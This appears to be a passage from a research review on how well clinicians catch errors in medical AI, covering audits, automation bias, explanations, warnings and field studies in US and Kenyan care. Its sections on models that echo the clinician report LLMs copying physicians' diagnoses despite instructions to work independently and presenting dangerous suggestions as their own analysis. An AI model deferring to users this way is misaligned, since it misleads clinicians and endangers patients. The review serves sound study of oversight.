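Two small mammogram studies found more difference than overlap between the errors of AI and human readers. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the AI did badly on 7 of 30 cases and most radiologists were wrong on 6. Only one case was in both groups, which is about what chance would produce. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* covers 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers missed, but not both. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with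 21 mm for those the human readers missed. Because of how the cancers were selected, the study can't measure how often both miss the same cancer, but it suggests that they have some different weaknesses.

### Auditing the overlap before adoption

Because overlap varies so much with the task and the model, Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure it on its own patients before adopting an LLM. A clinician would first record a diagnosis and plan without AI. The hospital would then run a fixed version of the model on the same information, score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance, and sort each case into one of the four cells in the table above. It would break down the results by type of case, because a model might be useful to clinicians for some patients and not for others. Finally, the hospital would repeat the exercise with clinicians using the model,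 to see whether they keep their independent judgement.

The hospital would also need a rule for rejecting a model. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for instance, rejecting it if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, with a stricter limit where an error could do serious harm. In their example, the limit is about 8.6 shared errors per 1,000 cases. The 15 observed have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 25. The model fails because even the low end of that interval is just above the limit.

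Passing the audit is much harder. An audit of 1,000 cases should find about 7 shared errors even if the clinician's and the model's errors are unrelated. To be confident that the true rate is below 8.6 per 1,000 cases, the hospital would have to find 2 or fewer. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of this size, and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. A hospital that can carefully check only 1,000 cases can therefore show that a model shares too many errors with a clinician, but it will almost never be able to show that the rate of shared errors is acceptable.

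Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. When failures must be extremely rare, no practical experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently.

Auditing a larger sample would not help where the reference standard contains the same error as the clinician and the AI. The audit would count both as correct, so it would understate how often they make the same mistakes. It would do so most where all the errors come from the same habit.

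Hospitals would have to repeat the audit whenever the model changes, because review may catch a smaller share of a more accurate model's errors. Suppose an update removes 40 of the 60 errors in the example that only the model made. The model's error rate falls from 7.5% to 3.5%, but the clinician would also make 15 of the remaining 35 errors, so the share that review would miss rises from 20% to 43%. Patients would be no better or worse off than before, as long as the clinician would have caught the 40 errors that the update removed.

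As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published the proposed breakdown for an LLM and unaided clinicians on cases from a hospital that was about to use the LLM. The Stockholm study comes close, but it tested image-reading software that the hospital was not using.

### Models that echo the clinician

Even if a clinician and a model make unrelated errors when working separately, they can start to make the same ones once either sees the other's answer. A clinician who sees the model's answer first may adopt it, as happened in the experiments on automation bias. An LLM that sees the clinician's answer first may do the same.

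Everett, Bunning and colleagues found this problem by accident in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), which tested a version of GPT-4 set up to work with doctors. Seventy US physicians diagnosed written cases. Some saw the model's analysis before giving their own diagnoses, while others entered their diagnoses first and then saw the model's analysis. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the patient independently before considering anything the physician had written.

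The model was supposed to form its own list of diagnoses, but it often repeated the physician's when it answered second. Everett and colleagues sampled 58 encounters, half with the model answering first and half with it answering second, and compared its list with the physician's own three diagnoses for the same case. The model's list included all three 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. The sample covered only two cases, and the researchers chose this comparison after the trial, so the exact percentages are not reliable, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

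Physicians scored higher with the model's help in both arrangements, but the trial did not measure how many of their wrong diagnoses the model copied. Repeating a correct diagnosis does no harm, but when the diagnosis is wrong, the physician may take the repetition as confirmation.

Suppose the model copies the clinician's answer in a random half of the invented 1,000 cases. Then 40 of the 80 cases where only the clinician was wrong become shared errors, raising the number of shared errors from 15 to 55. Copying also corrects 30 of the 60 cases where only the model was wrong. The model's overall error rate therefore rises only from 7.5% to 8.5%, and a hospital that tracked accuracy would notice almost nothing. But the clinician would now be wrong in 65% of the cases where the model is wrong, up from 20%.

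*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the clinician's input is wrong. The researchers gave LLMs 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first alone and then with poor suggestions for next steps and a clinician's list of diagnoses from which they had removed the correct one. They ran eight models in 21 settings, which differed partly in how much the model reasoned before answering, and again told each model to reach its own conclusions.

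The misleading input made the models less likely to include the correct diagnosis, by 5.4 percentage points on average, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points. GPT-5 dropped by 10.4 points with reasoning switched off, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped by 1.6 to 4.9 points with no clear pattern across its reasoning settings, so more reasoning didn't always help. These errors came from what the clinician had typed, not from the training data, although Lopez and colleagues suspect that training models to please their users makes them more likely to go along with misleading input.

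Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Other clinicians had rated each of the poor next steps by the harm it could cause. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. The models presented these steps as part of their own analysis, so a clinician would have had no obvious way to tell a repeated suggestion from an independent one.

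A model that resists wrong input may also resist correction. When Lopez and colleagues argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97% of the time, while GPT-5 with reasoning did so only 6% to 7% of the time. But when the clinician was right and the model wrong, GPT-4o always accepted the correction, while GPT-5 with reasoning did so in only about 27% of cases. GPT-5 with reasoning is still preferable for a second opinion, because its agreement carries some information.

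Lopez and colleagues tried adding a statement to the input that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. This restored the lost diagnoses in the three models they tried it on, and the models still benefited from good input. For models that are easily swayed, the researchers recommend getting the model's list before entering one's own. That exposes the clinician to the model's errors instead, unless the clinician has already written down an answer that the model can't see. It may also fail if the model reads the patient's notes, which often include an earlier doctor's diagnosis.

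## What makes reviewers better or worse at noticing errors?

A reviewer can only recognise wrong advice by comparing it with something else, such as the X-ray, the patient's symptoms or an answer the reviewer has already written down. Researchers have tried to improve that comparison by showing the reasons for the advice, delaying it, disclosing where it came from and warning that it may be wrong. Time pressure and long runs of correct advice probably matter too, but researchers did not test them in the studies below. Nor did they trace the wrong advice in any of these studies to flawed training data. In some studies they planted the errors, and in others a model made mistakes for unknown reasons.

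### Citations and explanations

A citation gives a doctor a way to check an LLM's answer, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged whether each passage the LLM cited supported its answer. When their initial answer was right and the LLM's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions if they judged that no citation supported the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did.

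It was reasonable for reviewers to give weight to the citations. Three physicians each rated the citations for 192 questions. The LLM was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But about four-fifths of the answers seemed to have support, and the percentages imply that these included 11 of the LLM's 24 wrong answers. A doctor who double-checked only the answers that seemed unsupported would not double-check those 11.

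The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and physicians judged them after seeing the LLM's answer. A physician who was already losing confidence may have been more willing to see support in a passage. So the citations may have caused only part of the difference between 23 of 25 and 8 of 23.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that some passages were about the right disease or drug but did not contain the fact needed to answer the question. A careful reader could notice that. But if an LLM learned a wrong dose from a textbook, a citation to the same textbook could support that dose. Checking the citation would then make the doctor more confident in the error.

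Explanations have a similar weakness. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive care doctors looked during what was probably the same sepsis simulation that Festor and colleagues used. Each planted recommendation appeared with four explanations at once, such as the factors that supposedly mattered most.

The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 looks in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The doctors still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings of particular explanations were unrelated to how much they had looked at them. A hospital that asks its doctors whether explanations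 help could therefore get a misleading answer.

Explanations can raise average accuracy even if they make errors harder to catch. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone, but that average may mostly reflect cases where the AI was right. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated those cases from the ones where the AI was wrong. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. An AI model was wrong about two of the 12 images each person saw.

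| What the person saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction with an explanation written by an LLM | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people responded the same way at other error rates, written explanations would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than about 42% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would include the explanations, even though they made each error more harmful.

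The LLM's task was to explain the prediction model's output. In one case the model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the LLM described the mole's features as signs of melanoma. It would explain an error learned from bad labels just as fluently. Heatmaps might in principle expose such an error by highlighting the wrong part of an image, but they made no clear difference when Jabbour and colleagues tested them with a deliberately biased model.

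### Answering before seeing the advice

If doctors record their own answer first, the AI can't influence it, and any disagreement is easy to see. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this with the same laypeople and with 153 primary care physicians, who had to name skin diseases from photographs. Half the participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and the others saw it from the start. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

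The researchers called participants deferential if they were wrong every time the AI was wrong. The share of deferential laypeople was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among those who saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, in those who also saw an explanation written by an LLM. But the study divided its physicians among eight conditions of about 19 people each, so 19 points is roughly four physicians.

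Seeing the AI's answer first made no clear difference to final accuracy in either group. But the AI was right in about four-fifths of cases, so the benefit of following it more closely in those cases could have offset any harm in the rest. The cases where the AI was wrong matter most for human review, and Xu, Hu and colleagues report worse results in those cases when its answer came first. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, by Zewe, describes a similar proposal in which the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

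Answering first doesn't ensure that doctors keep a correct answer. The physicians in the trial by Chanda and colleagues always answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the LLM was wrong. Answering first also takes time, which may defeat the purpose of a tool bought to speed up reading.

This remedy can help catch a learned error even when the model's output gives no sign of uncertainty. An emergency doctor who has already found the edge of a collapsed lung has a reason to question a "normal" result, however high the model's reported confidence. But a doctor who misses the collapse when reading alone will also write "normal", and the model's result will then appear to confirm that reading.

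### Knowing that the advice came from an AI

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested whether reviewers treat an AI's errors differently from a colleague's. Four radiologists checked mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each mammogram came with a first reading by either a commercial AI product or another radiologist, including any errors that first reader had actually made. Both kinds of reading used the same plain boxes to mark the images. The researchers randomly chose which first reading the second reader saw and whether to disclose its source.

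When the researchers compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from the AI rather than a colleague. Doubling the odds less than doubles the chance, so a second reader who would correct 40% of a colleague's errors, for example, would correct about 57% of the AI's.

Disclosing the source also raised the correction rate, from 13.6% to 19.1%. Sossavi and colleagues define this rate as the share of first-reader errors that the second reader corrected. But their full results show 213 corrections of 446 errors, or 48%, so 13.6% and 19.1% are probably shares of all readings.

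The readers' greater scepticism towards the AI mainly helped them reject false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, they rejected 49% of false alarms (193 of 394) but found only 38% of missed cancers (20 of 52). They were better at rejecting false alarms that looked less like cancer. They corrected the AI in 63% of cases where it had marked coarse, harmless calcium deposits, but in only 21% where it had marked a benign lump.

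The readers were also sceptical of correct advice. They dismissed a correctly marked cancer 13 times when the AI had marked it, but never when a radiologist had. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did, and those 13 dismissals are enough to explain the gap. Overall accuracy was also lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

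The second readers had received a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes, which may have made them more suspicious. Such a summary can't list an error nobody has found. Telling readers about an error would probably also help less when the AI has learned to leave out a finding, such as a lung collapse, than when it puts a box in the wrong place, because the reader still has to find the collapse without help.

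### Experience

Experience usually seems to help reviewers notice errors, though not always enough. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one.

In the newer dermatology study, physicians seem much more resistant to AI errors than laypeople. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, but the laypeople became much less accurate. According to Columbia DBMI, Xu attributes this to experts' ability to judge an explanation against what they already know. Xu, Hu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who were more often deferential than the physicians.

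But wrong advice could barely lower the physicians' accuracy, because they had to name a disease from a photograph alone, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Their low accuracy also makes the test for deference less reliable. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance (0.885²) of misdiagnosing both cases that the AI got wrong, and the study could then count that physician as deferential. The students may therefore have seemed more deferential partly because they knew less dermatology.

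*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues, partly from this study, that deference to AI depends on the user and the task and isn't inevitable. But the effect of explanations doesn't always vary with experience. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found no correlation between dermatologists' experience and how much explanations improved their accuracy.

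Experience is most useful for catching errors a model learned from its training data if the reviewer gained it somewhere those errors were uncommon. If a model is trained on reports from a hospital that leaves out small lung collapses, a radiologist who has worked there for twenty years is used to leaving them out too. A less senior radiologist from a hospital that reports them might be a better check on the model.

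### Time pressure, rare errors and repeated alerts

The registration for the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, reproduced by MedPath, lists time constraints, fatigue during long shifts and reduced vigilance among the factors that could worsen automation bias. These are plausible, but every doctor in the trial had the same 75 minutes for six cases, so it couldn't show the effect of time pressure.

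Reviewers miss more errors when they don't have time to check every AI output and can't tell which ones are likely to be wrong. If a doctor has an hour to review 60 AI readings of X-rays, and it takes three minutes to check one properly, the doctor can check only 20. If nothing on the screen distinguishes the wrong readings from the right ones, those 20 will include about a third of the errors on average, and even a highly skilled doctor can't catch the rest.

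Rare errors should also be harder to catch, because reviewers have less reason to expect them. More than a third of the women in the study by Sossavi and colleagues had cancer, compared with about 0.6% in ordinary screening. The researchers acknowledge that this high rate may have made the readers more vigilant and raised their correction rates, but they did not compare correction rates at different rates of cancer.

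First impressions may also matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people who saw an AI fail at the start were less likely to follow it later. An error that affects only uncommon cases may not show up early. If a model always misses small lung collapses, and they appear on one film in 200, there is about a 61% chance that the first 100 films a doctor reviews will include none.

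Reviewers could learn to dismiss alerts if false alarms are frequent. In the breast-screening study, 304 of the 420 areas the AI marked as suspicious were false alarms. Sossavi and colleagues suggest overload from false alarms as one possible reason for the 13 dismissed cancers, along with faint tumours and badly sized boxes. They did not vary the number of false alarms, so this remains a guess.

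The evidence is better on what happens when people see the same error repeatedly. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in which laypeople imagined being clinicians and classified 60 tissue samples for an invented disease. A sample was positive or negative depending on whether it had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI classified most samples correctly but always misclassified one kind, such as samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light. These errors were planted, but they closely resemble a systematic error that a model has learned.

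Participants saw the faulty advice ten times. In two of the experiments, people who had received no warning made the AI's mistake more often in the second five cases than in the first five. In the other experiment, the rate did not clearly change. Seeing the error repeatedly therefore did not reliably teach them to reject it, although the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and nobody told them when they were wrong.

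### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on AI for long enough might become worse at finding what it misses. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible polyps, growths that may become cancerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of whether doctors' performance without AI changes after they start using it.

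The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences in patients, the season or some other change over time could have caused it.

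The Hospitalist reports that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures they did with AI, down from 28.4% before they had AI. If the software helps to find adenomas, something else must have lowered the rate. The doctors may have lost skill, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas.

A newer trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

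| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced group still appeared to have improved, from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

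The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a smaller loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with any rate between about 23%, which would be a fall, and about 31%, which would be a rise. The two studies also measured different things, because one counted polyps and the other counted only adenomas, which are one type of polyp. Starting out with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI had better quality measures in later colonoscopies.

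None of these colonoscopy studies measured whether doctors became worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute's experiments address a narrower problem, that people may learn the AI's mistakes. In the third experiment, the researchers switched the AI off after 60 samples and had everyone classify another 25 alone. Participants who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the samples of the kind it had always got wrong, compared with 6% among those who had never used it.

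Something similar may happen to professionals. Vicente and Matute cite a case study in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. If those predictions reflect a flaw in the model's training data, a reviewer who absorbs the pattern is no longer an independent check on it. A test of general skill, such as a doctor's overall polyp detection rate, might not reveal this change.

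### Warning people about errors

Vicente and Matute tested several kinds of warning that a hospital could easily add to a screen. In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. In the other two experiments, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

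| Experiment and message | AI on | AI later switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: General warning, never used AI | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that warnings help, and that people respond more to an error rate than to the equivalent accuracy rate, although the difference between those two messages could be due to chance. The third experiment repeated the second with new participants and found that the warning had almost no benefit while the AI was on. Warned participants still made the AI's mistake about eight times as often as people working without the AI. The warning may have limited how much of the bias they carried over after the AI was switched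 off, but the difference between 15% and 24% wasn't clear enough to be sure.

Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 85% of those who had received a warning and 81% of the others said they had noticed errors, and both groups estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. They still followed the bad advice about a third of the time, so knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong evidently wasn't enough for them to recognize when to reject its advice.

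It should also have been easy for them to reject, because the rule was simple, the answer was visible in the picture, and people working alone rarely made mistakes. An emergency doctor looking for a faint lung edge has a much harder task, but also has training and responsibilities that volunteers in an online experiment don't.

A more useful warning would name the type of case the model gets wrong, such as "This model misses small lung collapses". It could work even if nothing in the model's answer indicated uncertainty. But somebody would first have to discover the fault, and the experiments tested only general messages and overall error rates.

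### Ratings from other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a warning that changed with each case. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the doctors saw the advice alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for the advice on each case. The rating was the average of scores from three LLMs from different families.

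Blinded reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning, and doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the entire benefit came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The light seems more likely to have helped doctors find the errors, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case.

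This is the most promising result for any of these remedies, but planted errors are an easy test. The researchers inserted the mistakes after ChatGPT had produced its advice, so the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. They would be more likely to share an error that ChatGPT had learned from medical text, because they probably learned from much of the same text. In the comparison by Zöller and colleagues, LLMs agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the LLMs were wrong.

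Suppose each of three models gives a low rating to 80% of wrong answers. If their failures are unrelated, all three will approve the same wrong answer less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If all three have learned the same false fact, they may approve a wrong answer based on it every time. The doctor would then see a green light next to a wrong answer. The citation results suggest this could be worse than no rating, since physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the evidence seemed to support the LLM.

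A rating system would be a better safeguard if at least one part of it did not depend on the same training text, for example by checking each dose against a maintained drug database. A trial could test this by using errors that several models make without prompting and measuring how often the system rates them green.

### Withholding uncertain advice

In Columbia DBMI's article, Xu argues that a good health AI should sometimes tell users, "You should not rely heavily on this answer." The system could also give no advice when it is unsure, which prevents uncertain advice from influencing the clinician at all.

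The difficulty is that a model trained on wrong labels can be confidently wrong. Suppose a system withholds its reading of an X-ray whenever its score for a collapsed lung is between 0.3 and 0.7, and reports "normal" below that range. Take a film with a true probability of a small collapse of 0.65. The formulas for random and systematic label errors give these results:

| Training labels | Score the model learns | What the doctor sees |
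|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.65 | No advice |
| 30% flipped at random | 0.56 | No advice |
| 60% of small collapses left out | 0.26 | "Normal" |

With correct labels, the system would have left this film to the doctor, but the omissions lower the score enough that it reports "normal". If radiologists had left out 90% of small collapses, even one with a true probability of 0.95 would score about 0.1. Random errors create the opposite problem. If 30% of labels were flipped at random, every score would fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and the system would never give advice.

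LLMs can also wrongly rate the evidence they have as sufficient. Chanda and colleagues built a system that searched guidelines and a textbook, then used another model to rate whether the passages it found were sufficient to answer the question. That model rated them sufficient for 2,207 of 4,855 multiple-choice questions, but the version of the system used in the trial still got about 13% of those wrong. On open-ended questions from recent case reports where the passages were also rated sufficient, it got 38% wrong, and a version built on GPT-5 got about 20% wrong.

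The physicians in that trial saw only answers that had passed this test. A rule that withheld advice when the evidence seemed insufficient would therefore have let through all the wrong advice that misled them. The researchers compared the models only on questions that passed, so their results don't show whether the answers the rule would have withheld were worse than those it would have let through.

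Withholding a model's low-confidence recommendations could still prevent some errors, as long as clinicians can handle those cases themselves. But the remaining recommendations may seem more trustworthy, so reviewers may check them less. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and withholding removes 30 of them. If reviewers used to miss half of the errors and now miss three-quarters, 15 of the remaining 20 reach patients. That is fewer than the 25 that reached patients before withholding, but more than the 10 expected if reviewers had stayed equally careful.

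For learned errors, a hospital could decide when to withhold the model's result based on the kind of case instead of the model's confidence. If a test with better labels showed that the model misses small lung collapses in patients without a chest drain, the system could stop reporting "normal" for films without a drain and send them to a radiologist without a result from the model. This would work even when the model gave a collapse a score close to zero.

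## What has human review caught and missed in real clinics?

The best evidence of what doctors do about an error known to come from training data is from a study of a US algorithm that selects patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusually full access to the algorithm's inputs and scores, the label it was trained to predict, and the enrolment decisions that followed.

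### A cost label that doctors could overrule

Hospitals and insurers use the algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. It predicts a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, without using race. Cost is a proxy label for need, and was a reasonable and common choice. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

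Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, possibly because they had more trouble getting care or less trust in it. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Removing that gap would have raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

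To test whether the label was responsible, the researchers trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year.

The hospital used doctors' judgement as well as the algorithm's score to choose patients for the programme. For each patient who scored above the 55th percentile, it gave the primary care doctor information from the patient's records and asked whether the patient would benefit. The hospital eventually enrolled 1.3% of the sample. The table compares these patients with those it would have enrolled under four other rules, which the researchers simulated.

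| How the programme chooses patients | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' decisions | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| The sickest among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Highest predicted number of active chronic conditions | 29.2% |

In the second and third rows, the programme takes as many patients from each score band as it actually did. "Sickest" means the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions.

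The doctors corrected only a small part of the error. Their decisions raised the Black share by 0.9 percentage points compared with a random choice among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing by predicted illness would have raised it by 10.9 points, so human review achieved about 8% of the gain from a better label. If the starting point is instead the 17.2% Black share from choosing by predicted cost, human review achieved 17% of the gain.

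Doctors could have corrected more of the racial bias, since choosing the sickest patients in each band of scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. But enrolment also depended on which clinic patients used, what insurance they had and whether they lived in a nursing home, and the simulations leave out such factors. The figures also describe the make-up of a group, so they don't show how often doctors missed errors in individual recommendations.

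The doctors probably corrected so little partly because the error was hard to see in any one patient. A score that is too low looks wrong only when compared with the scores of many equally ill patients, and a primary care doctor has no reason to make that comparison. The doctors also received no prompt about patients below the 55th percentile, some of whom may have scored too low because of the cost label.

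A simple check of the programme's fairness could also have been falsely reassuring. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 19.2% of those enrolled, so they appeared to be getting more than their share of places. However, they were sicker on average, so the researchers had to account for health when comparing patients.

The better label counts only diagnosed conditions, so it could still understate Black patients' needs if clinicians miss more of their illnesses. But clinical measurements also showed bias, since at the same score Black patients had higher blood pressure and worse laboratory results for diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

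In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Sebin (2026) use the case to argue that developers should justify a proxy label clinically before they train a model on it. They found little evidence so far on whether such governance reduces harm to patients. They also cite a study of a health-risk algorithm used throughout the US Veterans Health Administration, whose false positives increased over time. A model therefore still needs checking after hospitals start using it, even if its label was well chosen.

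### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on LLM advice in routine care comes from 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, run by Penda Health. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. From early 2024, clinicians could click a button in the patient's electronic record to send their notes, without identifying details, to GPT-4o and get advice during the consultation.

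In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). The most common problems were unsuitable medication (54 cases) and failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis (37).

The clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. The miss rate was 58% if partial adoption counts as a miss, and 22% if it does not. Both figures fall within the range found in the experiments that used planted errors or models' own mistakes, but these clinicians were treating real patients and did not know anyone would later study their decisions.

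The reviewers used written records to assess potential harm. They looked for problems such as a wrong diagnosis, an unsuitable drug or an unsafe dose, relying on Kenyan guidelines and their own judgement. They had half a day of training and a practice round, and a second reviewer checked only 10% of the cases. Of the 37 cases rated as major safety concerns, 10 came from a single reviewer. The researchers re-examined the major cases and concluded that many were matters of judgement rather than clear errors.

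That second look also shows that the 58% overstates how often the AI led a clinician into error, although it is still a fair measure of how often review failed. In most of the major cases, the LLM had left something out or agreed with the clinician, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. The reviewer had made that mistake first, and it would probably have stayed in the notes without the AI.

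Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. In 420 consultations, they kept to a potentially harmful plan from their first notes, although the LLM had offered helpful guidance in 362 of them. The tool helped to reduce a risk, fully or partly, in 118 consultations. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 22% of beneficial advice and 58% of harmful advice, and call for research into why. The difference may be partly because a clinician can "follow" harmful advice that endorses the existing plan by doing nothing, but must change the plan to follow advice that corrects it.

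Harmful advice may also have been hard to spot because the rest of the response was usually sound. The reviewers judged that all but 14 of the 1,469 responses agreed fully or mostly with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses were among those that agreed.

The study did not trace any of these errors to training data, though some are consistent with a model that learned mostly from other countries' records. For example, the LLM flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where lower readings are normal. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that inappropriate advice often reflected a poor fit with Kenyan primary care, as when the LLM recommended tests that the clinics didn't offer. But the reviewers classed only 3 of the 115 harmful responses as unsuited to the local culture or context. Other errors clearly had different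 causes. In one, the LLM misread the abbreviation for "fair general condition" as "female genital circumcision".

Penda's own clinical quality team checked the follow-up records and incident reports for the patients whose consultations included harmful advice, and found no resulting injury. That is reassuring, but a patient who got worse and went to another clinic might not appear in those records.

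### A trial that found no clear effect on patients

A later trial in the same 16 clinics measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

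Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were consistent with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

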